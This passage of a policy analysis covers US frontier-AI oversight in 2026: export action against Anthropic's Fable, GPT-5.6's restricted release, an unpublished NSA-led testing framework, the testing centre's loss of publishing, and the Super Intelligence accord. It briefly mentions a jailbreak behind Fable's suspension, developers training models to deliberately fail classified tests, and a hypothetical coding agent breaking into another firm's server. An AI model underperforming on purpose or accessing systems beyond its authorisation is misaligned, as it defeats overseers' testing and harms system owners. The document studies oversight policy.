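The legal basis was weak. A blog essay, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, works through the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce had used an "is informed" notice, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company in private that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The essay raises several problems:

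- Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, among them Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the letter to all foreign nationals and did not say which military uses it had in mind.
- Inside the United States, giving technology to a foreigner counts as an export only if it is "released" to that person. Someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or source code, only its answers.
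- The bureau had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic had complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The essay answers that the rules already face a similar problem with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The argument for the letter is stronger for the foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

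The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have given the directive a firmer basis by creating a control category for model weights, but in May 2025, under Trump, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

The letter did not formally breach section 3(c), because Commerce relied on export law. But ten days after Trump ruled out licensing under the order, Commerce was requiring a licence for a new model. The episode also weakens the main incentive to join a voluntary scheme. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch, and the government suspended the model anyway. A developer deciding whether to hand over its next model would have to assume that cooperation gives it no protection and that testers' findings might be used against it.

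Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### GPT-5.6 and the question of consent

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

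This went further than the order, which provided for officials to see a covered model before the partners did and to help choose the partners, but not to decide when the public could have it. The framework was still unfinished and, as far as outsiders knew, so was the classified test.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that these events showed the scheme was voluntary in name only, and that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later developer. Critics on the right had reached the same view of the scheme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the order an involuntary system of preapproval with requirements that nobody knew, including the administration.

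Conner's evidence for the threat is mostly the order of events. OpenAI agreed to a request, and there is no public sign that anyone threatened it. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that, on the day of the order, OpenAI also published a strategy paper calling for independent audits and for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspected that business interest played a part, since compulsory review favours large companies that can afford it. A telephone call is very different from a test that Congress requires and a civilian agency runs, so OpenAI's complaint three weeks later does not contradict the paper.

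Even so, OpenAI's managers very likely had Anthropic in mind. Officials had just shown that they could remove a rival's product from the market in an afternoon. A company could still refuse their request, but it would need a strong reason. It would be easier to tell whether consent was real if a developer had declined and released its model without consequences.

The two cases also opened the administration to criticism that it was improvising. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks, hired nobody to prepare for them, and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. RANE, a firm that advises businesses on risk, worried instead that limits on the release and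 export of American models could slow innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory.

### A finished framework that nobody published

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It did not release the text or the testing metrics, or give a date for companies to start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not say who had seen the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

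On 9 September, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and several senators had written to ask for information about it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

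It had not appeared by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, such as which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents a developer from sharing a model with other governments. The last question matters for Britain, whose institute helped red-team Fable. If companies that join the framework have to keep covered models from foreign testers, the wider American scheme would weaken the older British one.

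Developers that publish their model weights have a particular reason to want to see the text. The partner stage assumes that a developer can give a model to 50 organisations and keep it from everyone else, which these developers can do only until they release the weights. The trade body SIIA could raise the difficulties that NIST's first draft posed for such developers because NIST had published the draft.

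### Secrecy, speed and the NSA

Much of the criticism concerns the NSA's double role. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. A test that is too easy would cover harmless models and delay them. A test that is too hard or measures the wrong skills would miss a dangerous model, and the public would learn of the error only after an attack.

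Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models before the agencies decide. Their staff have security clearances, and the centres do not depend on money from AI developers. But the centres would be checking the NSA's work, and the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. This would make them less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

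She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which do not appear in the order or any other public document. With a month's head start on a model like Mythos, a bank could repair its systems while its competitors' were still exposed, and a security company could sell what it learned. Ropes & Gray expected a tiered system in which some firms regularly get the best models first. Conner wrote that, without published rules, an administration could in theory give a model to one party's national committee before an election and withhold it from the other's. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned, in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, that officials might use such powers against companies that had quarrelled with the administration. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made that concern more concrete.

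There are good reasons to classify the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them or, if it wanted to avoid the label, to fail them. The British institute wrote many of its 2024 cyber challenges in private so that models could not be trained to pass them. Classification also lets the NSA build tasks from real attacks, including methods that it uses itself or has seen foreign governments use. Publishing even the threshold might show adversaries what kind of attack the agency considers difficult.

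The reasons for keeping the test secret do not apply to most of the framework, which is secret too. Much of it covers ordinary administrative questions, such as whether the 30 days can be extended, what a company may do if it disagrees with the NSA, who qualifies as a trusted partner and whether officials may share a model with other agencies. The Biden administration kept companies' reports confidential but published its thresholds, definitions and draft rule. Critics also found the effect on developers odd, because a company could not sensibly decide whether to join a framework it had not seen.

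The argument for acting quickly is that defenders need time to install repairs, and a model that finds thousands of software flaws at once shortens the time they have. Ordinary rulemaking takes far longer than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reporting rule, for instance, was still unfinished a year after the bureau proposed it. The new order gave agencies 60 days, and they more or less met the deadline. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group representing major software and AI developers, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach" for putting critical infrastructure first.

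Thirty days is a short time to find out what a new model can do to a power grid, particularly if some of those days are spent on negotiating access and adapting test software. The American and British institutes had already found their testing time too short in 2024, with much weaker models. The May draft's 90 days would have allowed better testing, but would have kept the model from defenders for two more months.

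Collecting all this in one place also creates a target for theft. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems would hold sensitive details of the models together with information about unrepaired flaws. In 2024, critics of Biden's order had raised much the same concern about its reports. The new collection would be more useful to a thief than those reports, since unpatched flaws can be used the same day.

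## The testing centre and the White House accord, June to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 let the NSA decide which models count as covered, and the role of CAISI, the civilian testing centre, soon began to shrink. Within about a week of the signing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The centre went on testing models for the government.

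The same people described a quarrel over who should do the testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order had assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that the whole administration was working closely together. But a national security memorandum published that week mentioned security officials, but not the centre, in its section on AI threats. White House officials had also told the centre in May to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

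OpenAI sided with the centre, calling in its June policy blueprint for it to be strengthened and given more resources. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. A developer has an obvious interest in being tested by a civilian body whose staff it already knows rather than by a security agency that might delay its launches.

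### Leadership, money and control

Three people led the centre between April and July 2026. The White House forced out the first, Collin Burns, after it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then also became the centre's acting director, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The centre still had no permanent head in early November.

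The centre gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for running models. The $10 million figure comes from an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, published by PBS News on 8 November 2026 as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* and reprinted by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

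Burke's main news came from two former officials, who told her that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer her specific questions about the centre, and the reprinted article contains no reply from the Commerce Department.

In October, a Commerce official had told The Information, a technology news site, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of the story, also reported a plan to move three senior staff to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce.

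The two reports disagree about whether the White House took control or Commerce offered it. Both rely on anonymous sources, but these include current officials who support the move, so the change itself is fairly well established.

The centre is a unit inside NIST, and Burke overstated its position by calling it an independent division of Commerce. In 2025 Lutnick had renamed it and rewritten its tasks by announcement. Its independence depended on custom, mainly on technical staff testing models and publishing their findings.

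Some observers think working closer to Trump could bring the staff more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since a tester who reports to the president's advisers has a better chance of being heard. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, complained that American vetting had little influence over real outcomes, and the 2024 reports had never delayed a launch. But the advisers also want American companies to win, and one of them had just stopped the centre from publishing. Critics told Burke they feared that officials might change or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Without published reports, outsiders would be unable to tell if this happened.

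### What is lost when evaluations stay private

The July 2024 draft advised developers to publish their test methods and results, leaving out only what would endanger the public. Since June 2026 the government has not followed this advice itself. Developers presumably still receive the centre's findings and can fix the weaknesses it reports to them, but everyone else now gets less information about the tests.

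Mistakes are harder to catch when officials receive only a classified summary. The December 2024 report on o1 gave two different scores for the same cyber tasks, a conflict any reader could spot. An official whose summary included only one of those scores would have much less reason to doubt it.

Buyers also lose a way to compare models. The 2024 reports scored competing companies' models on the same tests. A developer's own report may compare its model only with the rivals and on the tests it chooses. A hospital or bank that wants the earlier kind of comparison now has to rely on developers or private testers.

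Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended in the same month as the halt, and the public knew about the jailbreak behind the suspension mainly from Anthropic. If the centre had published an assessment, outsiders could have judged whether Anthropic was playing the problem down or Commerce was exaggerating it.

The argument for secrecy is stronger than it was in 2024, because models have become far better at finding flaws and criminals could use a ranking of hacking ability to choose which model to steal or jailbreak. But the institutes had already found a way to publish scores while keeping the test questions private, and the centre could have delayed a report until the developer had fixed the problem. In 2025 Commerce had also put the centre in charge of "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security, according to the task list in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*.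 Keeping unclassified work secret needs a specific reason. The reported reason was that agencies were still carrying out the executive order, but the White House declared the framework finished on 3 August, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

Publication matters most where evaluators have not yet agreed on a method, as with agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told Burke that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they miss serious mistakes along the way, such as charging the ticket to a stranger's card. Evaluators have to read every step, and they will disagree about which steps count as mistakes. They can settle these disagreements much more easily if they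 see one another's work.

According to Burke, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

The centre continued some public work. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. It was the first product of a research agreement with the centre announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale wrote questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as risky.

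DualChem shows that the centre still works with industry and how the halt on publishing has changed that work. Scale, rather than the centre, released the results, and it has a commercial interest in more tests of this kind. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields.

Also in October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. The practices draw on federal standards for responding to cyberattacks and on the centre's testing experience, according to ExecutiveGov.

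### The accord

Companies disclosed during 2026 that their models had been involved in cyberattacks, and an Anthropic employee resigned in September, warning of the dangers of AI. Trump responded by asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

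The six companies promised four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. To see how the layers work, suppose a company is training an agent to write software, and the agent gets into another firm's server.

The first layer is the company's internal controls, which monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) in training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They ought to have blocked the agent, or at least raised an alarm. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and it would investigate why they failed and make sure they were fixed. The third is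 an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The quoted text would not stop the company from training the agent in the meantime. The signatories agreed to resolve problems "promptly" but did not define the word.

The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. As with the 2023 commitments, the Federal Trade Commission might act on a broken promise, but it would first have to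 learn of the breach, and the quoted text contains no promise to publish the auditors' reports.

### How much the signatories had already promised

All six signatories were among the twelve companies that METR had counted as having a safety policy by December 2025. The first versions of the three oldest policies already had something like most of the four layers, and the companies have since rewritten all three.

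| Promise in the accord | What the first frameworks contained | What the accord changes |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor abilities and alignment and prevent unintended hacking | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered cyberattack, biological risks and autonomy | Covers break-ins by the company's own models; sets no thresholds or testing schedule |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Anthropic had a named officer who reported to the board every quarter; OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that made recommendations | The team checks the controls as well as the models |
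| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | OpenAI promised independent audits at intervals it would set; Anthropic promised attacks by expert testers on level 3 models; Google DeepMind was still exploring the idea | All six companies make the promise |
| Independent board committee | Anthropic and OpenAI gave oversight to the whole board | A separate committee has to see that problems are fixed |

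OpenAI had made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board in September 2024, so the board committee, which looks like the newest of the four, had a precedent.

The outside auditor is a bigger change than the table suggests. In July 2023 the companies promised to let independent experts red-team their models, whereas an auditor under the accord examines the company itself. In the example, a red team might not have thought to test whether the agent would enter a stranger's server, but an auditor could have asked for the logs and found that nobody had read them for a month.

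Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company with weak controls that work as designed would therefore pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not set up a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. They agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which may eventually give auditors a better measure, though one written by the companies they audit.

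OpenAI's June blueprint had the same difficulty. It proposed, among other things, outside audits and transparency reports that readers could compare between companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint listed its duties side by side, although some cannot work until others are in place. Audits come late in that order because someone must first decide what counts as adequate. NIST's unfinished misuse guidelines could have given auditors a starting point, but the accord's quoted text does not mention them.

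The accord's four layers match ordinary company finance better than they match developers' safety frameworks, although OpenAI had been asking for outside audits since June. Listed American companies have internal controls over their accounts, usually a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors, compulsory since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, that oversees the audit. The accord reproduces that arrangement almost part for part, but leaves out the public authority that supervises auditors and the penalties for lying to them. The public record does not show who wrote the accord, but its resemblance to financial auditing is close enough to explain the layers without a safety framework.

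The quoted text contains no capability thresholds, no security standard for model weights and no condition for halting, the features that were peculiar to the frameworks. Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February, so it gave up nothing by signing. But the accord goes further than most federal documents since 2023 on keeping models under human control. Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as a danger, but NIST dropped the subject from its drafts, and Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities. In the accord, the signatories promised to monitor their models' alignment and to keep them from breaking into systems without authorization. The incidents of 2026 explain these promises better than any policy document does.

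The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had been promoting outside evaluation firms. Burke pointed out that a company can limit what such a firm sees or stop using it. The centre also depends on the companies for access, but not for income, and no company can dismiss it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would have once the largest companies had set up their own systems and hired their own evaluators. The accord's text, as quoted, includes no role for the centre, even though the centre already had testing agreements with four of the six companies.

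### A new word for AI

Hours after a White House lunch with technology leaders, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Trump said the older term no longer adequately described what the systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the text, gave the more practical motive that the public had turned against AI over electricity prices and jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails.

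The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An email spam filter fits that definition. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but a federal reference to "super intelligence" does not indicate how powerful a model is.

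The order changes the terminology in new documents but not companies' legal duties. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal commentary that warns that federal language may drift away from international standards and state laws. For instance, a state that has written NIST's AI guidance into a statute may have to decide whether the statute covers a successor document about "SI". Kratsios also had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact.

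The centre was one of the first bodies to change its name, and by 12 October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second renaming removed "AI" from the title, after Lutnick had removed "safety" in 2025.

The change is also a small exception to the way federal terms had developed. Executive Order 14110 and the NIST drafts shared words such as "red-teaming" with the companies. "Super intelligence" had industry precedents too, since Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, but that is a brand name unconnected to any safety policy. The federal definition also drops the meaning the word had for researchers.

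### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton had been director only since August and had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the financial reporting rules that the accord resembles. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four works at the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

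The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* described it as a coordinating body, not a regulator. The Force will consult consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure providers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

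The Force is to examine how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents involving AI, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). One such power is the Defense Production Act, which Biden's Commerce Department used to collect safety test results under an order Trump revoked in 2025. Reviving mandatory reports would be awkward for Trump, and Clayton's public remarks suggest he would not favour it. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal.

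Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thought the choice of Clayton and Michael showed the administration treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence counts slightly against this, since his commission protects consumers. Events at the centre since June support Toh's view. The staff whose job was to test models and tell the public about them have lost permission to publish, and some may be moving to the White House.

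### Proposals for Congress

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had questioned Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in 2024, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. A statute could give the centre a fixed mission that a Commerce Secretary could not change by press release. But unless Congress also required publication, the centre could be as silent as it was in 2026, and without a right of access it would still depend on developers to send it their models.

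The accord's signatories allowed for legislation of another kind, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that copied the four layers without changes would make audits compulsory but let each company decide what its auditors should look for.
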